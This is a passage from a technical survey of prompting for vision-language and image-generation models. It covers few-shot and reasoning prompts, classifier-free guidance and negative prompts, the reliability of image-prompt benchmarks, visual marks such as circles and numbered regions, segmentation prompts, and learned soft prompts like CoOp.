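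*Florence-2*, a Microsoft model (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), works similarly, with 1,000 steps. It describes an ordinary box by two corners, slanted text by four, and an irregular outline by as many points as it needs. Detection and outlining thus become text generation, so one model can do both without a special output layer for each.

PaliGemma puts the image first, then the prompt, then a line break, then the answer. Unlike LLaVA, it lets the image positions use information from the prompt, even though the prompt comes later. A prompt such as "detect crane" can therefore influence how the language model processes the image from its first layer. Beyer and colleagues chose this design to get as much as possible out of a small model.

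The fixed format makes outputs easy for other software to read, but it accommodates few requests that nobody planned for. For example, "Find the machine that is about to lift something" matches none of PaliGemma's training prompts. Beyer and colleagues did not intend the base model for direct use and fine-tuned it for each task they tested.

### Worked examples with pictures

A few-shot prompt for a vision-language model alternates images and text. It might contain a photograph of a harbour, the question "How many cranes?" and the answer "2", then a few more such examples, and finally the building site with its question and no answer. These are the accuracies on VQAv2 with different numbers of examples:

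| Model | None | 4 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% | – |
| Frozen, trained with blacked-out images | 26.2% | 33.3% | – |
| Flamingo, largest version | 56.3% | 63.1% | 67.6% |

Four examples raised Frozen's accuracy by 8.7 points, but they also raised it by 7.1 points in the version that had never received a usable image. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the text of the examples, which shows the model that answers should be short and which kinds are common. Flamingo's gain is harder to explain this way because its prompt for the zero-example condition already included two questions with answers, without their images, which gave the model some guidance on the form of an answer.

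Examples helped more on some tasks than on others. On a test of recognising hateful memes, Flamingo's score rose from 46.4 to 68.6 with four examples, and to 70.0 with 32. On STAR, a set of questions about videos, it rose from 39.7 to 42.4 and then stayed level. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 tasks, but not on VQAv2, where a system fine-tuned on 444,000 examples had reached 80.2%.

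A model also has to handle several images at once. Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo partly on 43 million web pages with pictures in their original places among the text. Each training sequence held at most five images, but the model could use 32. Lee and colleagues trained their connector only on single images. On questions with several images, GLM-5.2 gave no readable answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% when they removed the images from the same questions. Long prompts also take more computation in designs that place the image in the context. At 266 tokens per photograph, 32 examples would take up about 8,500 tokens before counting any text.

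### Asking for reasoning first

A step-by-step prompt asks for the reasoning before the answer, as in "List each crane from left to right, then give the total." The model uses what it has already written as context for each new token, so the total can depend on the list. Developers now often build step-by-step reasoning into the model. Gemma 4 has a marker for it in the system turn, while Qwen3-VL comes in separate "thinking" and "instruct" versions with different weights.

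The Qwen Team compared four models from 2025, each with less and more reasoning. MathVision contains math problems with figures. BLINK tests visual perception, such as judging which of two points is closer. OCRBench tests reading text in images and is scored out of 1,000. In each cell, the score with less reasoning comes first.

| Model | MathVision | BLINK | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.5 → 74.6 | 70.7 → 67.1 | 920 → 875 |
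| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 → 73.3 | 70.0 → 70.6 | 872 → 866 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 → 70.9 | 62.8 → 71.0 | 787 → 810 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57.7 → 64.3 | 62.9 → 64.1 | 750 → 764 |

More reasoning helped every model with mathematics. For perception and reading, the gains were mostly small, and Qwen3-VL got worse. Its two versions were trained differently, so the training may have caused the loss, not the reasoning. GPT-5's eight-point gain on BLINK makes this explanation more plausible. None of these comparisons measures the effect of adding a sentence like "think step by step" to a prompt.

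On a BLINK task that asks which of two points has the darker surface, GLM-5.2 scored 28.4% with the image and about 42.5% without it. The problem is probably what the image vectors convey about surfaces. Lee and colleagues suspect instead that reasoning over the image led the model away from a better first guess. But the model reasoned in both conditions, and when they scored the answer choices directly, with no written reasoning, accuracy with the image was almost the same, at 27.6%.

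A prompt can also call for an intermediate step when the input is speech. The smaller Gemma 4 models accept sound, which they process in pieces of 40 milliseconds, and the 12-billion-weight model turns each piece into an embedding without an audio encoder. To test how well the two smallest models translate speech into English, the Gemma Team used the prompt "transcribe then translate", which makes the model write down the original words first. The team used only that prompt, so the scores don't show how much the transcript helps.

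## How does a prompt steer the making of an image?

Suppose someone asks a text-to-image model for "a yellow crane beside a red truck". Most published designs are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps.

### From a sentence to a picture

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained such a model at OpenAI. Software adds noise to a captioned picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training reduces

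$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ the caption, $\epsilon$ the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. A heavily noised picture could be almost anything, so the caption improves the estimate. A dark diagonal smear is more likely to be a crane's arm if the caption mentions a crane. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a little and repeats.

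GLIDE's text encoder was trained together with its image network. Google's Imagen instead used T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, and kept it frozen while the image network was trained (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*). Enlarging the text encoder improved Imagen's pictures more than enlarging the image network did. On difficult prompts, people preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP's text encoder.

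The caption's embeddings, one per token, reach the picture through cross-attention. In Flamingo, each text position drew on image vectors, and here the roles are reversed. At every denoising step, each position $i$ in the picture computes

$$h_i' = h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

The network derives $q_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, from $h_i$, the picture's current state at position $i$. It derives $k_j$ and $v_j$ from the embedding of token $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. Where a truck is forming, "red" and "truck" should get large weights, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If positions on the crane also give weight to "red", the crane may come out red.

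Imagen first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models, which also use the text, enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels on a side. The first model therefore presumably determines how many cranes appear and where.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply follows these steps often matches its prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. The network makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

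$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

One network can make both estimates because training replaces some captions (about 10% in Imagen) with empty text. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, with $w=1$ the result is the ordinary prompted estimate, and a larger $w$ moves the result past that estimate, further in the prompt's direction.

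The same formula holds for the model's running estimate of the finished picture, and it is easier to follow there. Imagen's pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the prompt lowers the estimate from 0.30 to −0.10 at a pixel where the crane's arm might go, and raises it from 0.10 to 0.12 at a pixel in the sky.

| Pixel | No prompt | $w=1$ | $w=3$ | $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible crane arm | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −1.70 |
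| Sky | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

At $w=3$ a vague grey has become nearly black, so the arm is distinct, while the sky has hardly changed. At $w=5$ the first pixel is darker than black, which never happens in the training pictures. Saharia and colleagues found that large weights made images match the text better, but that these out-of-range values made them oversaturated and unnatural. At each step, they therefore choose a limit $s$ near the largest absolute pixel value. If $s$ is above 1, they clip every pixel to between $-s$ and $s$, then divide it by $s$. With $s=1.7$, the two pixels at $w=5$ become −1.00 and 0.12.

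A larger $w$ also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured this on a model that took ImageNet's class names instead of sentences. FID compares a set of generated images with real ones, and lower is better. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently. (Their $w$ is one less than the $w$ used here, so the table converts it.)

| $w$ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
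| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both measures. More guidance made the images more recognisable but less representative of the range of real photographs. Someone who asks for "a crane by the river" ten times at a high guidance weight $w$ will probably get ten similar pictures. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, since every step needs two estimates.

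The method is called classifier-free because it does the work of a classifier without training one. By Bayes' rule, $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$ is proportional to $p(c\mid x)$, the probability that a classifier would give to prompt $c$ for picture $x$. Guidance therefore samples roughly from

$$p(x\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)^{\,w-1}$$

which favours pictures that clearly fit the prompt. This is only approximate, and Ho and Salimans note that the learned estimates need not correspond to any actual classifier. Nichol and colleagues also tried steering with CLIP as the classifier, and people preferred the classifier-free pictures for both realism and match with the caption.

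**The negative-prompt field.** Some image tools have a second box for things the user doesn't want. The text $n$ in that box replaces the empty text in the formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)\big]$$

If $n$ is "bird" and suggests white feathers at the first pixel, with an estimate of 0.50, then at $w=3$ the result is 0.50 + 3 × (−0.60) = −1.30 instead of −0.90. The picture moves away from the bird as well as towards the construction crane. At $w=1$ the two $n$ terms cancel and the box has no effect. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) points out that even at higher weights the box doesn't guarantee that the object will be absent. The formula only moves the estimates away from "bird", and no step checks the finished picture for birds. Writing "no birds" in the description works differently, because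 the word "bird" then becomes part of $c$.

### Systems that rewrite or plan first

Many recent systems have a language model expand the user's sentence before the image model receives it. "A crane by the river" might become a paragraph about a yellow tower crane, its position on the bank and the light. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on prompts built from templates, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, and people checked a subset of the images against the original versions. The share of images with every element right rose from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev and from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. FLUX.1-dev gained the most even though part of it uses CLIP's text encoder, which cut off the end of many rewritten prompts because it only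 reads the first 77 tokens.

Rewriting can matter more when a prompt requires working something out. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose numbers add up to 131. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of graded images that met all the hard requirements rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that need a calculation, the share rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, probably because the language model did the arithmetic and the image model only had to draw the answer. On spatial prompts it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, though with about 90 prompts per category this could be chance. Rewriting with PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for the task, barely changed the overall share (15.1%).

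Other systems use one model for both text and images. *LogicVal* (Sam Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT Image models as autoregressive, meaning that they generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Google hasn't published enough about its Gemini image models to classify them. A model that handles both text and images can write a plan before it draws. For example, ATLAS, the model presented in *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026), reasons about the layout first. Its 80-billion-weight version did about as well as Google's Nano Banana Pro on T2I-CompBench, an older test of prompts with several objects.

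### Judging whether an image matches its prompt

Researchers usually let software do the judging, and the software has often been wrong. GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts. An object detector looks for the requested things and CLIP identifies their colours. Kamath and colleagues had people check the images of eight models on the same prompts, and four of the results were:

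| Model | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The detector had trained on ordinary photographs, where a dining table usually has chairs or people around it, and it can miss a perfectly good table in a newer model's picture. *EPIC* (2026) gives a similar account of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. (It didn't recheck the images that GenEval had passed.)

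In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings for each image. In their own scoring method, a language model first lists the objects, attributes, counts and positions in the prompt. A detector that accepts any object name then searches the image for those objects, helped by synonyms such as "seabird" for "albatross". A vision-language model identifies the colour, shape or texture of each object found, and the method checks positions with simple geometry.

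Four people rated 500 images from 1 to 5. The correlation between SANEval's scores and the rounded average ratings was 0.222, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship. It was −0.030 for GenEval and −0.016 for CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench. For counting, both older scores had correlations below −0.2, so images with better scores tended to get slightly lower ratings. The comparison included only objects that all three methods could handle, so unfamiliar objects can't explain this. The raters also agreed well with each other.

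SANEval's advantage is small in absolute terms. Its correlation of 0.222 with people's ratings accounts for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. The correlation drops to 0.104, or about 1% of the variation, when the average ratings are left unrounded, which keeps more of the raters' information.

These results weaken many earlier claims of progress. Kamath and colleagues note that papers usually report gains of two or three points on GenEval, far less than its error of up to 17.7 points. The error also differs between models, so Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores below Qwen-Image on GenEval even though people rate it slightly higher. Large differences are safer, since Qwen-Image is far ahead of Stable Diffusion 2.1 both on GenEval and in people's ratings. The near-zero correlations are for single images, so they matter most when someone uses such a score to choose the best of several pictures.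 Averaging over hundreds of images reduces random errors, but not the errors a detector makes consistently.

Newer automated judges do better when they answer narrow questions. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that, for some kinds of error, a vision-language model was more likely to call an image correct when it also saw the original prompt. The researchers therefore ask the model questions such as "How many dogs are in this image?" and compare the answer with the prompt afterwards. This method agreed with people 67.4% of the time, against 57.7% for VQAScore, which asks whether the image shows the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues also have software draw a box around each object and check the boxes before a program counts them. On 117 difficult questions, agreement with people was 91.5% with the boxes and 68.4% without them.

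### Counting, attributes and positions

Attribute binding means giving each colour, shape or texture to the right object. Hayes and colleagues tested FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion for 27 kinds of failure, including failures of attribute binding, using 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each kind. People judged every image. SANEval covers six newer commercial models, including GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4, with about 5,000 template prompts and 250 handwritten ones. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

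| Skill | FineGRAIN, images judged correct | SANEval score, template prompts | SANEval score, handwritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | 0.52–0.61 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Colour | 40–97% | 0.55–0.63 | 0.31–0.57 |
| Shape | 3–60% | 0.25–0.35 | 0.17–0.32 |
| Texture | 23–63% | 0.43–0.50 | 0.34–0.48 |
| Position | 10–50% | 0.34–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |

The two tests score counting differently, which helps explain why their results look contradictory. SANEval gives half marks for the right object in the wrong number, so a model that always drew three cranes when asked for four would score 0.5. Hayes and colleagues gave no partial credit and wrote their prompts to provoke errors, for example by asking for exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas. Their score of zero doesn't mean that these models could never draw two of anything. SANEval's scores follow human ratings only weakly,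 so its smaller differences between models mean little. Models did better on colour than on shape in both tests. In SANEval, average shape scores fell from 0.37 with one object to 0.13 with more than ten, while colour scores fell only from 0.62 to 0.41.

Longer prompts fail more often partly because they contain more elements to get wrong. In GenEval 2, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts got 85.3% of individual elements right. The prompts have three to ten elements each, so if errors were independent and equally likely, about 38% of the images would be completely right, compared with the actual 35.8%. The small gap suggests that few of these failures come from requirements interfering with each other, which Vatsa and colleagues argue is another cause.

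*LogicVal* further supports their argument. Sam Abraham and colleagues asked for simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, with logical conditions such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". The best of four models, which included GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, satisfied 84% of prompts with one condition and 20% with several. If its errors on each condition were independent, it would satisfy 59% of prompts with three conditions and 35% with six. However, the tests with several conditions had only 50 satisfiable prompts and may have contained a harder mix of conditions. The researchers told the models to draw an empty scene when the conditions contradicted each other, but the best one did so for only 23% of these prompts.

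*GenOlympiad* has the most recent scores, from autumn 2026. The table shows the percentage of graded images that met every hard requirement, and GPT-4.1's rating of their looks out of 10.

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | All areas | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 4.62 |
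| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 5.51 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 | – |

These percentages don't measure how well models handle ordinary requests. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2% on this test but 0.89 out of 1 on the old GenEval, according to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026). The percentages are more useful for comparing versions. OpenAI's four image models from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5 scored 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%. This steady rise suggests that Vatsa and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that incremental changes to existing designs won't produce reliable composition, although the latest score is still low.

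GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page whose code drew the picture, so it could set the number of objects and their coordinates exactly. Although it isn't an image generator, its pictures met more of the requirements than any image model's, but GPT-4.1 rated them less attractive than those of Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5.

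## Can a prompt be a mark drawn on the image?

Suppose the building site has three yellow cranes and a user asks about the middle one, which is half hidden by scaffolding. Describing it takes a long phrase, and the model has to work out which crane the phrase refers to before it can answer. Drawing a circle around the crane is quicker and leaves the model less to work out. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) argues that text is the natural way to express what something is, but an image can be better for expressing where it is.

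### A red circle

CLIP only scores how well an image matches a text, so it can't report a position. Shtedritski and colleagues used it to find positions by making many copies of a photograph, each with a thin red circle in a different place. To find a dog's right ear, they scored every copy against "an image of the right ear of a dog" and took the circle from the best-scoring copy. The usual alternative was to crop the image around each place and score the crops, which removes the surroundings.

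On photographs of birds, CLIP matched the names of body parts to the right points 46.5% of the time with circles and 15.8% with crops. Random guessing would get 8.2%. Requiring each name to go to a different point raised the two scores to 58.2% and 25.5%.

The gain was less consistent for whole objects. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ are sets of phrases, each of which identifies one object in a photograph. RefCOCO+ excludes phrases about position.

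| Test | Crops | Red circles |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 43.5% | 58.6% |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| RefCOCO+, people | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| RefCOCO+, other objects | 43.9% | 45.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on people. The crop results come from an earlier system, so other differences between the two systems may also have contributed.

Nobody trained CLIP to respond to circles, but Shtedritski and colleagues think it learned this from web images that people had marked by hand. To check, they used software to search six million images from CLIP's training data, then looked through the 10,000 most likely candidates themselves. They found 70 with drawn marks, or about 0.001% of the six million. The true share could be higher because they didn't inspect the rest.

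Learning from so few examples seems to take a large model. On the bird test, the best CLIP model scored three times as high as one of the smallest (58.2% against 19.1%). Size alone isn't enough, because a model with six times as many weights as the best CLIP model, trained on a different collection of images, reached only 50.4%. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that the collection's creators filtered for attractive pictures and so removed many of the marked ones.

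Circles worked better than arrows, squares or crosses. Red was the best colour, but on average it beat the others by only two to four points, less than the variation between circles of different sizes.

A circle can also change what CLIP predicts about the thing inside it. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP classify 1,000 computer-generated faces with positive labels such as "honest person", neutral ones such as "person", and criminal ones such as "thief". Their main CLIP model chose a criminal label for 63.9% of the faces without a circle and 80.9% with one. For photographs of real people, the share rose from 29.8% to 47.9%. Most of the other CLIP models showed the same effect, though one chose criminal labels less often when the computer-generated faces were circled. The likely cause is that news reports circle suspects and missing people.

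### Numbered regions

A single circle helps only if the user already knows which crane matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, marked everything in the picture instead:

1. A segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, divides the picture into regions, such as each crane, the truck and the sky.
2. Software writes a number on each region. It starts with the smallest region and places each number as far as possible from the region's edges, avoiding areas that smaller regions already occupy.
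3. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, receives the marked picture with a question such as "Which crane is nearest the truck?"
4. GPT-4V answers "2", and software looks up the outline of region 2.

On RefCOCOg, a similar test with longer phrases, GPT-4V found the right object 25.7% of the time without marks and 86.4% with them. Most of this jump probably comes from an easier task rather than better vision. Without marks, GPT-4V had to write out the coordinates of a box, which it did badly, while marks let it choose from regions that another model had already found. Models like Qwen3-VL, whose training included writing coordinates, should gain less from marks.

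The sample was also small, at 177 objects in 100 images, because GPT-4V had no programming interface yet and Yang and colleagues had to enter the pictures into ChatGPT by hand. The margin of error is about five points either way, so GPT-4V's 86.4% is not clearly better than the 86.1% of Grounding DINO, a specialised detector.

The quality of the regions limits the method. When Yang and colleagues replaced the segmentation model's outlines with ones from human annotators, the average overlap with the correct outline rose from 75.6% to 90.1%, so more than half of the shortfall came from the segmentation model.

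Marks can also mislead. In one picture, the number labelling a backpack was on its wearer's upper body, and GPT-4V gave that number when asked for the person's. Numbers are a poor choice of mark for a page of arithmetic, where they look like part of the problem. Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could barely interpret the marks. Yang and colleagues guess that GPT-4V had learned from labelled figures and charts, but OpenAI hadn't published its training data.

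### Clicks, boxes and phrases for segmentation models

Segmentation models also take clicks, scribbles and boxes as prompts, an idea that *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, traces to the 1990s. In *Segment Anything*, Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) turned it into a general task, in which any point, box or rough outline should produce a reasonable mask (the set of pixels that belong to the object). Their model, SAM, processes the picture once, and each new prompt then takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

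When a click is ambiguous, a model that outputs only one mask tends to average the possibilities into one that fits none of them. SAM therefore outputs three masks, each with a confidence score. For a click on the crane's hook, they might cover the hook, the hook with its cable, and the whole crane. During training, only the best of the three counts towards the error, so each output can specialise in a different reading of the click.

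As SAM improved, the time professional annotators needed per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. SAM then produced 1.1 billion masks for its own dataset without human help.

Kirillov and colleagues also demonstrated text prompts but didn't include them in the released model. SAM 2 extended clicks to video in 2024. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added short phrases and example boxes. Given "yellow crane", or a box around one of the cranes, SAM 3 returns a separate mask for every matching object. It handles only simple noun phrases, and a phrase like "crane" could mean either the machine or the bird.

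On a new test of such phrases, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best competing model and 72.8 for people. The score combines the quality of the masks with how reliably the model recognises whether the object is in the picture. Carion and colleagues built the test with much the same process as SAM 3's training data, which probably favours SAM 3. On LVIS, an older dataset, its lead over the best earlier result was smaller (48.5 against 38.5).

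SAM 2.1 got clearly more out of a single click than the original SAM, but SAM 3 brought no further improvement. These are the average overlaps with the correct mask, in percent:

| Model | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

One click often doesn't settle which object the user means, which probably limits how much a better model can gain from it.

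SAM 3 also allows a direct comparison between pointing and describing. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, it scored 58.8 with a phrase, 76.8 with a box around one example, and 78.1 with both. The comparison favors the box, because it shows the position of one of the objects the model has to find. Carion and colleagues also compared giving example boxes with perfectly correcting one object at a time. After three boxes, the examples were ahead by only two points, so what SAM 3 infers about the other objects adds only a little.

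Meta released the latest version, *SAM 3.1*, in March 2026. It takes the same kinds of prompt, and the update notes for *SAM 3* describe it as much faster at tracking many objects in a video, with no loss of accuracy. Segmentation models can also supply the regions for drawn marks, as in *MarkIt* (2026), which applies the marks to video.

### How much the style of a mark matters

Researchers also use marks to test models' visual perception. In the BLINK benchmark's relative-depth task, a model must choose which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In its correspondence task, the model gets a picture with one marked point, such as on an animal's ear, and must choose which marked point in a second picture shows the same part.

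Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, noticed that some of BLINK's marks were dots and others were boxes or arrows, and that changing a mark from red to blue altered one model's accuracy. They built a larger benchmark, VPBench, with the same two tasks and 35,088 annotated images. Each question appears in many styles, so VPBench has only about 2,000 different questions, compared with 224 in BLINK's two tasks. The default mark is a small red circle with a label above it. Sixteen alternatives change its colour, shape or size, or the text, size or position of the label.

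Changing the style of the mark changed accuracy on the same questions by up to 21% across nine models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows some results for VPBench's correspondence task, as changes in percentage points from the default.

| Model | Default accuracy | Blue mark | Smaller label | Larger label | Label to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | −2.1 | +1.9 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
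| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | −4.0 | +0.6 | −4.8 | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | +0.1 | −17.1 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | −2.1 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −4.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.9% | −2.6 | −10.3 | +0.3 | −1.6 |

Averaged over all nine models, the smaller label changed accuracy by 5.3 points, up or down, and the blue mark changed it by 1.6. The largest drops may have happened because some models couldn't read the small label. A person would also do badly with illegible labels, so these drops are weaker evidence of fragility than a drop caused by colour.

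**Separating style from chance.** Different questions can also change a score, so Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew a random sample of the questions, allowing repeats, and computed a model's accuracy on that sample with the default mark and with a new one. The quantity of interest is the difference

$$\Delta^s=\mathrm{acc}^s_{\text{default}}-\mathrm{acc}^s_{\text{new}}$$

for sample $s$. A sample with hard questions lowers both accuracies, so the difficulty largely cancels out. They repeated this many times and called an effect significant if the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero.

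Every model had at least one style with a significant effect. That alone is weak evidence, because testing 16 styles this way would produce about 0.8 false positives per model on average. But chance can't explain a 17-point drop on a test of this size.

Model rankings can change with the choice of questions when the test set is small, even if the marks stay the same. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from VPBench, each about the size of a BLINK task, and the rankings differed considerably from set to set. At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, which is larger than the gaps between many of the models.

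The larger test set makes rankings much steadier. On VPBench's correspondence task, 15 of the 16 styles moved no model by more than one place, but the smaller label dropped Llama 4 Scout from third to sixth. Rankings on relative depth were less stable. For example, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red marks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with blue ones.

Feng and colleagues also showed that someone could favour a particular model by choosing the style of the mark. On a set of BLINK depth questions, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, ranked fourth with the default mark. A larger label lifted it to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 77.65% to 76.47%. In their introduction, Feng and colleagues credit a square mark with this rise, but in their detailed results the square lowered InternVL3-8B to eighth, with 63.53%. These scores are all multiples of 1/85, which implies that there were 85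 questions and that InternVL3-8B led Gemini 2.5 Pro by one answer. The square lowered its score by eleven answers, which is harder to dismiss, although Feng and colleagues had picked the example to show a large effect.

**Image compression** changed rankings too. The team discovered this by accident when its members got different results from runs that should have been identical. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which people can hardly notice at quality settings above 70. Across four settings, the rankings on BLINK's depth task shifted repeatedly, while those on MME, which depends more on knowledge, changed only once. In a blog post about the work, *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, Feng and colleagues add that the changes shrink a lot with more questions, so small test sets probably account for much of this effect. Changes that people barely notice can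 still matter, though. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a test of 15 models with 49 kinds of distortion, slight blur or resizing sometimes reduced accuracy more than strong noise did.

Feng and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to treat red circles as a cue because red marks are common in their training data or in the benchmark. Their results only partly support this hypothesis. On the correspondence task, blue marks lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but green and yellow marks lowered it by only 0.6 and 0.4. No style was best for every model.

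In *VP-Bench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the shape of the mark also matters. They tested 28 models on eight shapes in 355 variations. Boxes and ovals generally worked better than filled masks and traced outlines, even though masks and outlines show more precisely what the user means. Describing the mark in the question, for example as "the red box outlining the target region", also helped, particularly with complex shapes.

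Feng and colleagues recommend testing models on more questions and averaging the results over several styles of mark. Benchmark makers should publish clean images with the coordinates of the marks, so that others can redraw them, and use fixed settings for compression, resolution and numerical precision. They should also report confidence intervals and treat models as tied when their intervals overlap substantially.

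## Can a prompt be learned instead of written?

Writing a good prompt takes trial and error, because small changes can matter a lot. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) that adding "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by more than five points on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Training can find the prompt instead. A model first turns every word of a prompt into an embedding, so it can also take a soft prompt, which consists of embeddings that match no word.

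### From language models to CLIP

Learned prompts come from work on language models. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang placed trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer of a language model and kept the model's own weights fixed. Lester and colleagues proposed prompt tuning the same year, which adds trainable vectors only at the first layer. Training adjusts the numbers in these vectors in small steps to lower the model's error. It can't adjust a written prompt this way because there is no word halfway between "photo" and "picture".

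Soft prompts can also produce outputs that no written prompt of the same length does. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted the language model LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. When they replaced the token with a vector they could vary freely, they got at least 46,812.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues brought soft prompts to CLIP with a method called CoOp. The prompt for label $k$ becomes

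$$T_k=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,c_k]$$

where $c_k$ is the ordinary embedding of the class name and the $M$ trainable vectors replace words like "a photo of a". All labels share the same vectors. With $N$ labelled images, where $y_i$ is the right label for image $I_i$, training reduces

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\tau s(I_i,T_{y_i})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\tau s(I_i,T_k)}}$$

The fraction is the softmax probability of the right label, calculated as it is with written sentences. In the invented crane example, the right label gets 87.6% with clear sentences and 26.8% with an ambiguous one, which gives losses of 0.13 and 1.32. Training passes the error back through the frozen text encoder and changes only the vectors.

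Each vector has 512 numbers, the width of CLIP's word embeddings, so with $M=16$ CoOp trains 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers. A mid-sized CLIP model has about 150 million weights, roughly 18,000 times as many. Zhou and colleagues also tried separate vectors for every class, which takes about 8.2 million numbers on ImageNet. Separate vectors did better than shared vectors on some datasets of similar-looking classes, such as car models, but mostly worse with fewer than eight images per class.

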